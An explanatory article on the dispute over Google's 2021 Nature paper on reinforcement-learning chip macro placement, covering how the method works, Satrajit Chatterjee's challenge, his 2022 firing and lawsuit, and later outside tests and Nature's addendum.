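# Satrajit Chatterjee's 2022 firing from Google and the dispute over its chip-design paper

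## The 2021 Nature paper and how its chip-layout method works

In March 2022 Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager in its research division. He had led work on a paper that disputed research Google had published in *Nature* in June 2021. The Google researchers had claimed that a machine-learning program can lay out parts of computer chips in hours, and do it as well as human experts or better. Google confirmed in May that it had dismissed Chatterjee "with cause" and declined to elaborate, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*.

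### Macro placement

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory subsystems and compute units. Engineers describe each block by its netlist, which records the components and the connections between them. *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020), Google's plain-language account of the method, divides the components into two kinds. Standard cells are small logic gates, and a block can hold millions of them. Macros are large pre-designed pieces, typically memory arrays, and a block may have a few hundred. Macro placement, the main part of floorplanning, means choosing a position for every macro so that no two overlap and the gates still fit well around them.

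Component positions matter because they affect the length and crowding of the wires. A signal takes longer to cross a long wire and uses more energy, so placing connected components far apart makes the chip slower and increases its power use. Each region of the chip also has room for only so many wires. If too many have to cross the same spot, some must take detours, and in bad cases the wiring cannot be completed and engineers have to redo the layout. Designers express speed as slack, the time a signal has to spare before its deadline. Worst negative slack is the shortfall on the slowest path, and total negative slack is the sum of the shortfalls across the block. Positions can also affect area, because the software that finishes a layout may add or enlarge gates to drive long wires.

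Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) note in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm finds the best layout in reasonable time for every large case. There are roughly 10²⁹³ ways to assign 100 macros to separate cells on a 30-by-30 grid, including layouts in which neighbouring macros overlap. The goals also conflict, because packing connected parts tightly shortens the wires but crowds them. Checking a single layout properly with commercial software takes many hours, sometimes more than a day.

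### Google's method, step by step

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Google's RL chip-layout method has been called Morpheus inside the company, Circuit Training in its public code and, since 2024, AlphaChip. The April 2020 preprint *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues) is the fullest open description of the original version.

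1. Software divides the canvas into a grid of at most 128 by 128 cells. The experiments used about 30 rows and columns on average.
2. A partitioning program groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, cutting as few connections as it can.
3. The agent, a neural network, places the macros one at a time, generally the largest first. It gives every grid cell a probability, a mask strikes out the cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, and the macro goes to the centre of the most probable cell left.
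4. A force-directed step places the clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and pushes overlapping components apart.
5. A formula computes the proxy cost, a quick estimate of the layout's quality. The agent receives the negative of that cost as its reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to earn more next time.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat many times. The reward is zero until the last macro is placed, so a poor early placement shows up only in the final score. When training ends, software snaps the macros to legal positions, and a commercial tool places the individual gates and measures the result.

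For the proxy cost, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a test of the method at the University of California, San Diego, used this formula:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength starts from the smallest rectangle that encloses all the points a wire must join, and takes half its perimeter:

(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

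So three pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6) count as 3 + 5 = 8. The formula averages this over all connections and scales it by the size of the canvas. Density is the average over the most crowded 10% of grid cells. To measure congestion, the method compares the wiring that passes through each cell with the room available, and averages the worst 5% of the values.

The method uses a proxy only for speed. An RL agent needs hundreds of thousands of examples, and checking 100,000 layouts one after another, at even one hour each, would take more than eleven years. Google's team wanted a score within milliseconds.

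The weights have varied. Cheng and colleagues report that the *Nature* authors gave 0.01 for both density and congestion, that the public code used 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and that Google engineers then recommended 0.5 for both. These differences greatly affect what the agent learns. On one block in the preprint, the agent's layout had a wirelength cost of 0.047 and a congestion cost of 0.87. At a weight of 0.01, congestion adds less than 0.01 to the total, so wirelength dominates. At 0.5, congestion would add about 0.44, about nine times the wirelength term, if the later code scales the two in the same way.

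The formula includes neither power nor timing. Mirhoseini and colleagues relied on wirelength's correlation with both. Igor Markov, a placement researcher, disputes that this is enough. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), he argues that timing is hard to predict before the wires are in place, and that later steps that don't involve RL optimise it. Markov has a stake in the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who themselves helped develop the method, write in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that he co-wrote Chatterjee's critical paper and works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

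### Pre-training

An agent that starts from scratch begins by placing macros at random and has to learn everything on the block it is laying out. Pre-training means training it on other blocks first. For the preprint, the team collected 10,000 layouts of varying quality, 2,000 for each of five netlists, and trained a network to predict their wirelength and congestion. They then removed that network's final layer, used the rest as the agent's front end, and trained the agent on up to 20 blocks of Google's own AI processors, the tensor processing units (TPUs).

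A pre-trained agent can place an unfamiliar block in under a second, or improve on that layout with some hours of further training on the block, known as fine-tuning. Goldie and Mirhoseini say the pre-trained agent puts macros near the edges from the start and leaves space in the middle for the gates, an arrangement that an untrained agent has to rediscover. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the untrained agent needed 48 hours to approach the results the pre-trained agent produced in six.

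The pre-training behind the main results in *Nature* took 48 hours, which Google's figure of "under six hours" doesn't include. Markov calls the omission misleading, since rival methods need no such preparation. Goldie and colleagues regard learning from earlier chips as the key advantage of their approach. A fair comparison would depend on how many new blocks use the same round of pre-training, because a company that lays out dozens of them can spread the 48 hours across them.

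### The rival methods

Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, starts from a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. It keeps every improvement. In the standard version, it accepts a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T, the "temperature", falls during the run. Accepting some bad moves early lets the search escape from layouts that no single small change can improve. The technique dominated chip placement until the mid-1990s, then became less popular because it is slow on large circuits. Markov says it performs strongly with up to about 100,000 movable components. A few hundred macros and a few thousand clusters are well within that range, so annealing is a serious competitor here.

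Annealing can also work on the same grid with the same proxy cost, so the agent can be tested by replacing it with annealing and keeping everything else the same. Mirhoseini and colleagues did this in the preprint, running annealing 128 times per block and keeping the best result. Annealing took 18 hours, while RL took at most six, and annealing's layouts had on average 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion. How well annealing does depends heavily on which moves it may make and where it starts, and Chatterjee's group later criticized those choices.

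RePlAce, an academic program from San Diego, treats components as electric charges that repel one another, each with a charge proportional to its area, so crowding raises the system's energy. The program moves all the components at once, in whichever direction lowers a combination of energy and wirelength. In the preprint, it took 1 to 3.5 hours, compared with 3 to 6 for RL. It requires smooth cost functions, and Google's team argued that routing congestion and timing are hard to express that way. Markov objects that they ran RePlAce on clustered netlists, when its designers meant it for full circuits with millions of parts.

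Commercial placers are harder to describe because their code is secret. Cadence's Concurrent Macro Placer, sold as part of a larger product since 2019, positions macros and standard cells together. The baselines published in 2020 and 2021 included no commercial placer. Goldie and colleagues say that standard licences forbid public comparisons. They also say that their method beat two leading products in a blind internal study in May 2020, one by 13 to 4 with three ties and the other by 15 to 1 with four ties, but outsiders cannot check these scores.

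### What Google claimed

In the preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that their method produced layouts "superhuman or comparable" to those of human experts in under six hours, while the best alternatives needed experts and took several weeks. Their evidence came from five TPU blocks, whose layouts they evaluated with a commercial tool. Each cell below gives the results for RePlAce, the human designers and RL, in that order, and lower values are always better.

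| Block | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 / 136 / 84 | 233.7 / 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.70 / 3.74 / 3.59 | 52.14 / 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 97 / 75 / 59 | 6.6 / 98.1 / 170 | 3.52 / 3.56 / 3.13 | 61.07 / 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 193 / 18 / 11 | 3.9 / 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.36 / 1.42 / 1.38 | 18.84 / 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 58 / 52 | 11.2 / 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.21 / 2.17 / 2.21 | 27.37 / 29.16 / 28.50 |
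| 5 | 156 / 107 / 68 | 254.6 / 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.24 / 3.23 / 3.28 | 31.83 / 37.99 / 36.59 |

RL beat the humans on worst slack in all five blocks. On power, it did better in three blocks and slightly worse in two, and the wirelength results split the same way. The humans did better on total slack in three of the five blocks, and the authors left that measure out when they listed where their method outperformed or matched the manual layouts. RL's area was within 1% of the human figure in every block except block 2, where it was 16% smaller. "Comparable" therefore reasonably describes most of these results, and the claim of "superhuman" performance rests largely on worst slack and on block 2.

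RePlAce had the shortest wires on three blocks, but the authors ruled its layouts for blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable because they missed the timing or congestion limits. The timing limit was soft. A layout failed if its worst slack was "significantly" above 100 picoseconds, and the human layout passed with 136.

The *Nature* paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, again had Mirhoseini and Goldie as lead authors. They now claimed layouts superior or comparable to human ones "in all key metrics", including power, performance and area, still produced in under six hours. They said human experts needed months for the same work, up from several weeks in the preprint. The main results table again covered five TPU blocks and compared RL with human designers and RePlAce on wirelength, area, power and slack. Markov points out that the authors did not report those chip measurements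 for the remaining baseline, annealing.

All five blocks were proprietary, and the authors withheld the number, sizes and shapes of the macros in them. They said Google was already using the method on its next generation of TPUs. Inside Science's *Artificial Intelligence May Be Better Than Humans at Designing Microchips* (2021) reported that the chips were being manufactured, and that the researchers thought the strategy might help with city planning and vaccine distribution.

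### What a fair comparison needs

Chip designers have long been able to compare methods without giving away secrets. Patrick Madden, who studies chip design at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM (2023) that everyone runs their private tools on the same public circuits and then shows the others the layouts. One such set, from 2004, includes 17 circuits with many macros. According to Markov, one of *Nature*'s peer reviewers asked for results on it, but the paper appeared without them. Goldie and colleagues say that public test circuits made for older manufacturing processes differ physically from modern chips, on which congestion sets in at lower density. They say a method developed on TPUs may therefore need different weights on the older circuits.

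A fair comparison also requires tuning competing methods with equal care. When methods keep improving the longer they run, Markov asks for better quality in equal time, equal quality in less time, or both. The preprint partly met this standard by allowing annealing the same processor hours as RL. The comparison with human designers is weaker because Markov found nothing in the *Nature* paper about their qualifications or effort. Five blocks is also a small sample for comparing slack, which can vary widely between runs of the same method.

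Others could settle such points with the code and data. The *Nature* authors said that the supporting data were in the paper and its extended data, and that the code was available from them "upon reasonable request". Google put code online in January 2022, seven months after publication, but never released the TPU blocks.

*Nature* published the paper with a welcoming commentary by Andrew Kahng, a San Diego professor who had helped write RePlAce and had reviewed the paper for the journal. Kahng later said he was Reviewer #3, who, according to Markov, had asked for the public circuits. In the commentary, Kahng recalled Arthur C. Clarke's line about advanced technology and magic, and wrote that to long-time practitioners the results "can indeed seem magical". According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *計算機科学:人工知能がコンピューターチップの設計をスピードアップ*, which includes an English text, Kahng argued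 that better, faster and cheaper automated design would help sustain Moore's law, the rough doubling of components per chip every two years. He also argued that Google's use of the layouts in its next processors showed that they were good enough for mass production. He expected the semiconductor industry to "redouble its interest in replicating the authors' work". He later retracted the commentary.

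## The dispute inside Google and the firing, 2020 to May 2022

Most of the detail about the dispute inside Google comes from Chatterjee, who sued the company in May 2022 and later signed, under penalty of perjury, a *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). The complaint quotes many internal emails, but he and his lawyers chose the extracts. He makes some allegations only "upon information and belief", which means he doesn't claim to know them firsthand. Google's version comes from its public statements, from declarations its managers filed in the case, and from the reply that Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean published in 2024.

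### Chatterjee's assignment

Chatterjee had a doctorate from Berkeley in chip-design software and had worked at Intel and in finance before he joined Google in September 2018. In November 2019 he moved to a research team called Kernel, where he reported to Anand Babu. Chatterjee says part of his job there was to judge whether Google could sell its layout method. Kernel ran its own experiments to find out, so testing the method against its rivals was work Google had given him.

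The two sides disagree about how their relations began. According to Android Police's *Google fires another researcher as it confronts challenges with AI*, Goldie told the New York Times that Chatterjee asked to manage the project in 2019 and that she and Mirhoseini turned him down. Chatterjee says a member of their team told him privately in early 2020 that annealing was beating RL and that the team's two leaders did not want to acknowledge it. He also says Jeff Dean, who headed Google's research division and oversaw the project, shut him down in January 2020 when he asked for comparisons with other methods.

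The preprint appeared in April. Chatterjee states in the complaint that it contained no comparison with annealing, but he is wrong. Mirhoseini and colleagues included one, and RL did better. His better argument is that annealing did better than RL in Kernel's later experiments.

### The comparison on 20 blocks

In May 2020 Google compared its reinforcement learning (RL) method with human designers and two commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind procedure in which the engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final quality measurements. A panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings and ties, and the team revealed which method had made each layout only after both rounds. RL most often produced the best layout, followed by the humans and then the commercial placers. The rankings gave RL scores of 13 to 4 and 15 to 1 against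 the two placers.

Chatterjee objects to how the team produced the layouts that the judges saw. In June 2021 he wrote to Dean that Google's method had taken 13 first places with eight different variants, and that the team might have tried many more variants. The eight differed in their algorithms and cost functions, and some also used annealing. The commercial placers ran on default settings, without their makers' help in installing or tuning them. He says that more than a third of the runs of Cadence's placer failed, and that the team counted the failures as losses without investigating them.

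Blind judging cannot correct for either problem. If two methods were equally good and luck decided every block, a method that got two tries per block, with only the better result counted, would win about two-thirds of the time, and 13 out of 20 is 65%. Google hasn't published how many variants its team tried on each block, or whether it picked them before seeing the results, so the calculation shows only that one extra try per block could produce such a score.

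If Cadence's placer had one run per block, at least seven of its runs failed. Goldie and colleagues don't identify which score belongs to which placer, so removing seven wins from Google's total would change either 13–4 to 6–4 or 15–1 to 8–1. Google's method would still lead, but only narrowly in the first case.

The figures from Chatterjee's side are also slightly inconsistent. Babu wrote in a September 2020 email that the two commercial placers together had "almost as many" first places as Google's method. That November, Chatterjee wrote that Google's method won only half the cases, but in 2021 he credited it with 13 first places out of 20. Ties might account for some of the difference.

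That summer Kernel circulated a slide deck concluding that the commercial placers were "competitive with Morpheus", which made it harder to justify building a tool instead of buying one. This undercut the claim that existing alternatives needed human experts and several weeks, but it did not refute the preprint's comparison with human designers.

### The cloud deal and the November memo

The results mattered commercially because Google was negotiating a possible cloud-computing contract with a chip-design software company, which Chatterjee calls "Company S". The contract was worth about $120 million, or that amount per year according to one of his emails. Company S had provided training sessions and licences for its placer for the May comparison. If Google's method did well enough, the two companies would move to a second phase with more designs.

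On 1 September 2020 Babu and Goldie discussed what to tell Company S. Babu wanted to make clear that the method did not win on every block. Goldie replied that the team had no evidence on whether it worked beyond Google's AI chips, so making no claim was safest. She suggested keeping Babu's earlier statement that the method compared favourably overall. She wrote that if Google added that it did not want to turn the method into a product, Company S "will naturally assume that Morpheus doesn't compare *that* favorably".

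Chatterjee reads the exchange as proof that Goldie and Mirhoseini knowingly withheld information to win the contract. The emails he quotes support a weaker claim. Goldie preferred a vague answer to the actual results, but she expected Company S to draw an unflattering conclusion from it, which was unlikely to help win the contract. Chatterjee urged Babu to say outright that each side had won some blocks and that the method's advantage did not justify more investment in selling it.

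On 13 October he sent Dean, Goldie, Mirhoseini and others the results of a new experiment. Kernel had replaced the RL agent with annealing inside Google's own system, much as in the preprint. This time annealing "seems to reliably outperform" RL, including a stronger version called GRL. Kernel had not checked whether GRL was repeating layouts it had memorised in training. Around the same time, Chatterjee says, he warned three senior colleagues that Google could face fraud charges if it kept telling commercial partners that its method was superior.

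In November, Chatterjee sent a memo to six managers. He wrote that several members of the chip-layout team had concluded that its core claim, that RL outperforms existing algorithms, was "simply not true". He said that Goldie and Mirhoseini had met such concerns with hostility, and that Dean's public support for the project kept people quiet. He also objected to one of Dean's slides, which described the method as outperforming the "strongest commercial auto macro placers". Chatterjee wrote that he was choosing not to allege wrongdoing or ask for a misconduct investigation, partly because an investigation might leak. In the emails that followed, however, he said that Kernel had prevented "potential fraud" against Company S.

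Managers disagreed about Chatterjee's conduct. Quoc Le, who supervised Goldie and Mirhoseini and co-wrote the preprint, accused Chatterjee of undermining the project and trying to shut it down. Samy Bengio, a senior director, accused him of undermining colleagues behind their backs. Babu replied that he had seen the project's leaders avoid people who disagreed with them. Eli Collins, a vice president of product management, saw neither "cheating" nor "bullying". He described researchers who were excited about early results and perhaps hyped them, and "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to a partner. Megan Kacholia, another vice president, agreed with Collins. Chatterjee rightly cites Collins as a defender, but Collins also rejected the most serious charge against the other team.

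The managers settled on a joint "reconciliation" study, which Kernel finished in March 2021. Annealing and RL reached similar scores on most blocks, and annealing did better on crowded ones. Annealing was also faster and did not use TPUs. According to Chatterjee, Joe Jiang, a chip-layout team member who co-wrote both the preprint and the *Nature* paper, reran the experiments and got consistent results. If so, the study is the best internal evidence for Chatterjee's scientific case, because someone from the other side checked it. Its finding is more modest than the October one, however, because the two methods scored similarly on most blocks.

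### The warning and the missing authors

By then Google's Employee Relations department was investigating Chatterjee over a complaint that he attributes to Goldie, Mirhoseini or both. On 15 April 2021 Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning, in which Google said he had criticised another team's research unprofessionally, including by making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered his performance rating and his pay, and ruled out a promotion that year.

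Chatterjee disputes much of Google's account. He denies that he called the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", and that he admitted lacking proof of fraud. He says the investigators never asked him about the two phrases, never interviewed the person who supposedly heard them, and never examined the substance of his concerns. It is hard to tell whether Google warned him for alleging fraud or for how he did so, because Google describes the two as a single offence.

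*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) came out in *Nature* on 9 June. Chatterjee says he had not known that Google had submitted it the previous November. The preprint lists Babu and Sungmin Bae, a member of Kernel who reported to Chatterjee, as authors, but the *Nature* paper lists neither. Chatterjee presumed in an email that the team had dropped the two because their findings "were not positive". The author lists do not show why the names are missing. Android Police also reported a dispute over whether the paper had skipped Google's internal approval process. Goldie answered that a revision of the 2020 paper did not need full approval.

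A few days after publication, Dean cited the May 2020 comparison on an internal mailing list. Chatterjee wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking that Dean step aside from the matter because of a conflict of interest. He also asked to post the comparison's limitations on the same list. Jay Yagnik, a vice president who reported to Dean, told him not to. Another researcher, Amir Yazdanbakhsh, asked Chatterjee to restore his name to the report on annealing. Yazdanbakhsh had removed it at the request of his manager, James Laudon, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, and wrote that he feared retaliation.

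### Stronger Baselines

In June 2021 Chatterjee, Bae, Yazdanbakhsh and a fourth Google employee began writing a paper on their results, with help from outside scientists including Markov. The paper, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, has two main comparisons.

They ran Google's method and RePlAce on 17 public circuits from 2004, the set that the *Nature* reviewer had asked for. RePlAce's wirelength was 26% better, and it used roughly 1/100,000 as much computation.

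They attributed the gap to the coarse grid. Each macro goes at the centre of a grid cell, so no two can share a cell, however small they are. On a canvas 6,000 units wide with 30 columns, for example, each cell is 200 units wide. Two macros 50 units wide could sit side by side with their centres 50 units apart, but the grid forces them at least 200 apart. This lengthens every wire between them, and the effect multiplies in a circuit with hundreds of small macros. A finer grid would reduce the spreading but give the agent many more positions to choose from at every step. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) reports wirelengths of 44.1 for RL and 27.5 for RePlAce on one of the circuits, ibm10, so RL's wires were 60% longer.

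These circuits are hard to lay out on a grid because they are densely filled and contain many macros of different sizes. Markov estimated that components covered around 60% of the area in Google's TPU blocks, which would make them emptier than these circuits. The result therefore shows a weakness in the method, but not how much it matters on the chips Google built it for. RePlAce was also running in its fast mode, so a slower run might have widened the gap.

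The second comparison used 20 of Google's own TPU blocks. Chatterjee's group thought the *Nature* paper had tested a weak form of annealing, which could swap, shift and mirror macros. The group added two operations, "move" and "shuffle", along with a quick way to choose the starting layout. They then gave annealing and RL the same proxy cost to minimise and the same computing time.

Annealing beat RL when each had six hours. It still won when the group pre-trained the RL agent for 48 hours before giving it six hours on the block. The group did this pre-training on the test blocks themselves, which should have favoured RL. If the numbers are right, they count against the argument that experience with earlier chips is the method's main advantage.

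In both comparisons, the group measured wirelength or proxy cost and, as Markov notes, did not report power or timing. Neither comparison included a commercial placer or a human designer. A lower proxy cost shows that annealing is better at the task Google set its agent, which is a fair test of the RL component, but it doesn't guarantee a better finished chip.

### The review committee's refusal

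Around 1 November 2021, the group asked Google for permission to publish. By then, Employee Relations had opened a second investigation into Chatterjee over complaints about Kernel's experiments. The investigation ended on 11 November with a finding that he had not broken company policy, though Google let the April warning stand.

Yagnik set up a special committee to decide on the paper. He and its chairman, Jon Orwant, were both in Dean's reporting line. Chatterjee complained that the committee could not be independent because Dean had co-written the paper, and says that Yagnik refused to change it. But Goldie and colleagues call it "an independent committee".

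They quote the committee's reasons from a declaration that Orwant filed in the lawsuit. The committee found the draft's claims and conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". It also noted that others had independently reproduced the results of Google's method on the original data, which in its view cast doubt on the much weaker RL results in Stronger Baselines. Goldie and her co-authors say they gave the committee one-line scripts that produced significantly better RL results than the draft reported, and that these results beat the draft's improved annealing. They add that they still do not know how Chatterjee's group arrived at its numbers.

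This is a serious objection, because a comparison means little if one side ran the losing method badly. But outsiders can't check either version, because Google hasn't released the TPU blocks or the scripts' output. The objection also applies mainly to the annealing experiments. Reproducing the method's results on Google's own blocks does not explain why it did so poorly against RePlAce on the public circuits. And by Chatterjee's account, Jiang had rerun the reconciliation study a year earlier and found RL no better than annealing.

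Goldie and colleagues date the refusal to February 2022. Chatterjee says he was still discussing the paper with the committee that month, and that it told him of the decision on 23 March. Both accounts could be right if the committee decided some weeks before telling him.

### The firing and the first public accounts

On 14 March, while Chatterjee waited, Employee Relations contacted him a third time. He believes someone had accused him of using the word "fraud" at a committee meeting in February. He says he had avoided the word because of the warning, though he concedes his statements implied it. He had also told Yagnik that if the committee blocked the paper, he would have to go to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. When the refusal came, he repeated that plan. Yagnik then asked for permission to dismiss him, according to the complaint, and Google fired him.

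In the complaint, Chatterjee dates both Yagnik's request and the firing to 23 May 2022, which cannot be right because the same document gives 6 May as the filing date. He probably meant 23 March, which would put the refusal and the firing on the same day. Silicon UK and Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) both reported that Google fired him in March. A firing on 23 March also fits Chatterjee's statement that an older draft of Stronger Baselines leaked after his employment had ended, since slides by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues date the draft's appearance to 28 March.

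Someone posted the draft anonymously. Chatterjee says he didn't post it and doesn't know who did. Two Google employees confirmed to Reuters that the paper was genuine, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022). On 7 April Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president, tweeted that the company stood by the *Nature* work, which had been "independently replicated, open-sourced, and used in production at Google". The replication was independent only in a limited sense, because another team at Google did it.

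Chatterjee alleges, on information and belief, that in the same month Laudon told Yazdanbakhsh he would not be promoted because he had spent considerable time on Stronger Baselines despite guidance to work on other things.

The New York Times first reported the firing on 2 May. Google said only that Chatterjee had been "terminated with cause". According to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)*, the company called the *Nature* research "thoroughly vetted" and said that the rebuttal "did not meet our standards". One Google researcher complained to Reuters that the leaked draft had unfairly exposed anything the company published to doubt.

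Goldie told the Times that Chatterjee had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. In Android Police's summary, she said she had answered his concerns with evidence that he ignored, and accused him of a "campaign of misinformation". The first reports describe no specific incident that would show whether this was harassment or persistent criticism of her research.

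Chatterjee's lawyer, Laurie Burgess, denied the accusations. Inquirer quoted her as saying that his goal had always been "transparency about the science", and that he had pressed Google for two years to address the problem. She accused Dean of trying to "repress the release of all relevant experimental data", except results that supported his favoured hypothesis.

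## Tests of the method after the firing, 2022 to 2026

When Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, a version of its layout method had been publicly available for about two months, so outsiders could test his scientific claims without relying on him or on Google. But they couldn't repeat the *Nature* experiments, because Google kept its TPU blocks private. Much of the later argument is about whether the outsiders' substitutes were fair.

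### The public code

Goldie and colleagues say that preparing Circuit Training, the public code, took more than a year. Google had to check export rules and remove links to its internal systems. TF-Agents, a Google team that maintains RL software, first reproduced the *Nature* results with the original code, then wrote its own version and reproduced them again. These reproductions are evidence that the RL results didn't come from a mistake in one team's program. But Chatterjee's main complaint was about the rival methods, annealing and RePlAce, and rerunning RL cannot show whether they were tested fairly.

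The release left out the annealing code and, until 2024, a pre-trained model. Google supplied the proxy-cost calculation and the force-directed step only as compiled programs, which people can run but not read. Goldie and colleagues call the method fully open-source because every line of the RL part is public. Markov answers in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that nobody can reproduce the published results without Google's private training and test blocks. He is right about the results, though outsiders could still run the method on other chips.

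Google added more code on 10 June 2022. According to TILOS's *Our Progress*, the San Diego team's project log, the step that groups standard cells into clusters used a location for every component as input. Those locations came from physical synthesis, an earlier design stage that Google ran with commercial software from Synopsys. The *Nature* paper had not mentioned them. The agent did not receive the locations directly, but if they improved the clusters, the commercial tool deserved some of the credit for the agent's layouts.

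### The 2023 San Diego study and Google's objections

Cheng, Kahng and three colleagues worked on their test for about a year, with help from Google engineers. They rewrote the two hidden functions and built the improved annealing that Stronger Baselines describes. They then tried the methods on three public designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, each in one version for the 45-nanometre (nm) generation of manufacturing technology and another for the newer 12nm generation.

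Kahng presented the results at a chip-design conference in March 2023. Communications of the ACM (2023) reported that his presentation brought into the open a dispute that some experts had avoided discussing publicly. Human experts usually beat Google's RL method. In Markov's summary of the study, Cadence's placer did best, followed by annealing and then RL. He cites runtimes of 32.31 hours for RL, 12.5 hours for annealing and 0.05 hours (three minutes) for Cadence. Google's method did beat RePlAce, which failed to produce a layout for two of the six test cases.

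RePlAce did much better than Google's method on older public circuits. Patrick Madden of Binghamton averaged wirelengths over 18 chips, using San Diego's results for Google's method. In *Updates Spark Uproar*, published in Communications of the ACM, he reported average wirelengths relative to RePlAce's of 1.17 for annealing and 1.35 for Google's method. *Stronger Baselines* had reported the same gap, with RePlAce using 26% less wire than Google's method (1 / 0.74 is 1.35). The similar figure from a separate team matters because Google's review committee had doubted that draft's RL results.

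Goldie and colleagues published a detailed rebuttal in November 2024, expanding on Goldie and Mirhoseini's March 2023 statement. Their main objection was that the San Diego team had not pre-trained the agent. They compared this to judging AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game. Cheng and colleagues point to Google's January 2022 instructions, which described results from training from scratch as "comparable or better" than the paper's fine-tuned ones. The San Diego team had therefore followed Google's guidance but tested a weaker version of the method than the one behind the main results in *Nature*.

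Goldie and colleagues also objected that the San Diego team used less computing power than the *Nature* team. The San Diego team used eight GPUs and 26 experience collectors, the processes that try out placements for the agent to learn from, while the *Nature* team used 16 GPUs and 512 collectors. Having fewer collectors mainly makes training slower. Goldie and colleagues cite a 2022 Google experiment in which more GPUs gave better layouts. But that experiment stopped at eight GPUs, so it doesn't show that 16 would do better, and the researchers who ran it recommended using eight.

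They had a stronger case on training time. The San Diego team had posted training curves for four of its six test cases, from runs that stopped after 160,000 to 350,000 steps. Two of the curves were still improving when the runs stopped, and the other two had jumped oddly partway through. The team later trained for longer. According to Markov, this improved some chip measurements and worsened others but did not change the overall ranking.

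The rebuttal also called the 45nm and 12nm designs unrepresentative of modern chips. It answered the San Diego team's complaint about missing data by making the same complaint about the team, which had not supplied the 45nm netlists despite more than ten requests.

Markov says Google's engineers reviewed the San Diego study carefully and raised no objections. Goldie and colleagues say the engineers had confirmed only a simple training run on Ariane, and had warned the San Diego team about the computing power and the proxy-cost weights. The team did follow the engineers' advice on the density weight.

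### *Nature*'s investigation

On 20 September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper saying that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. The journal withdrew Kahng's commentary the next day, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*, the retraction notice said that new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment.

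The investigation ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote a message from Karl Ziemelis, the journal's chief physical sciences editor, who proposed an addendum instead of a correction because "there is little that actually needs correcting". They describe this as a finding "entirely in our favor". Ziemelis's wording is more guarded, since it leaves room for some corrections, and he still wanted the paper updated. But it does mean that *Nature* looked into the complaints and let the performance claims stand.

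*Nature* published the addendum on 26 September 2024 and removed its note. The addendum disclosed that the method had used initial locations from physical synthesis, and reported a test of their effect on one more TPU block. It also stressed pre-training and stated that Google had used the method in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. Google released a pre-trained model the same day and announced it in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

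Goldie and colleagues report a test on one TPU block in which the wirelength was 5,176 with the initial locations and 5,133 without them, so the locations gave no advantage. A reader commenting on *Updates Spark Uproar* objected that the addendum's single block was sparsely filled, so a bad layout might be unlikely with any method. Markov complained that Google had not released the pre-training data, so nobody could rule out that it included a test circuit.

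### Markov's article and the conflicts of interest

Markov posted his critique as a preprint in June 2023 and published it in Communications of the ACM in November 2024. He compares Google's claims with Stronger Baselines and the 2023 San Diego study, adding no new experiments, and concludes that the *Nature* paper did not improve on existing methods. He also accuses its authors of cherry-picking and misreporting, which they deny.

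He presents the evidence as coming from three "nonoverlapping" groups of researchers. Goldie and colleagues objected that he had helped write Stronger Baselines and did not say so in the article. The article ends by thanking the Stronger Baselines team for their "dedication to science". The omission is serious because the article's argument depends on separate teams agreeing, and readers could not tell that the person comparing them belonged to one. The omission does not affect San Diego's measurements. According to Wikipedia, the article now carries an expression of concern from its publisher, which is investigating "the content and transparency of disclosure".

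The article didn't mention Markov's job at Synopsys either, although it was publicly known by then. DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* described him as a scientist at a competitor. But the commercial placer he praises comes from Cadence, a different vendor from his employer.

Kahng has interests on both sides. He reviewed and praised the *Nature* paper, but he also helped write RePlAce, one of the programs the paper claimed to beat. The *Nature* authors have the most at stake because the method is theirs. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google in August 2022, were back at Google DeepMind by the time of their 2024 reply, and have since moved to a spin-off called Ricursive, according to Wikipedia. Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that some experts would not speak openly because Google gives research resources to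 computer scientists.

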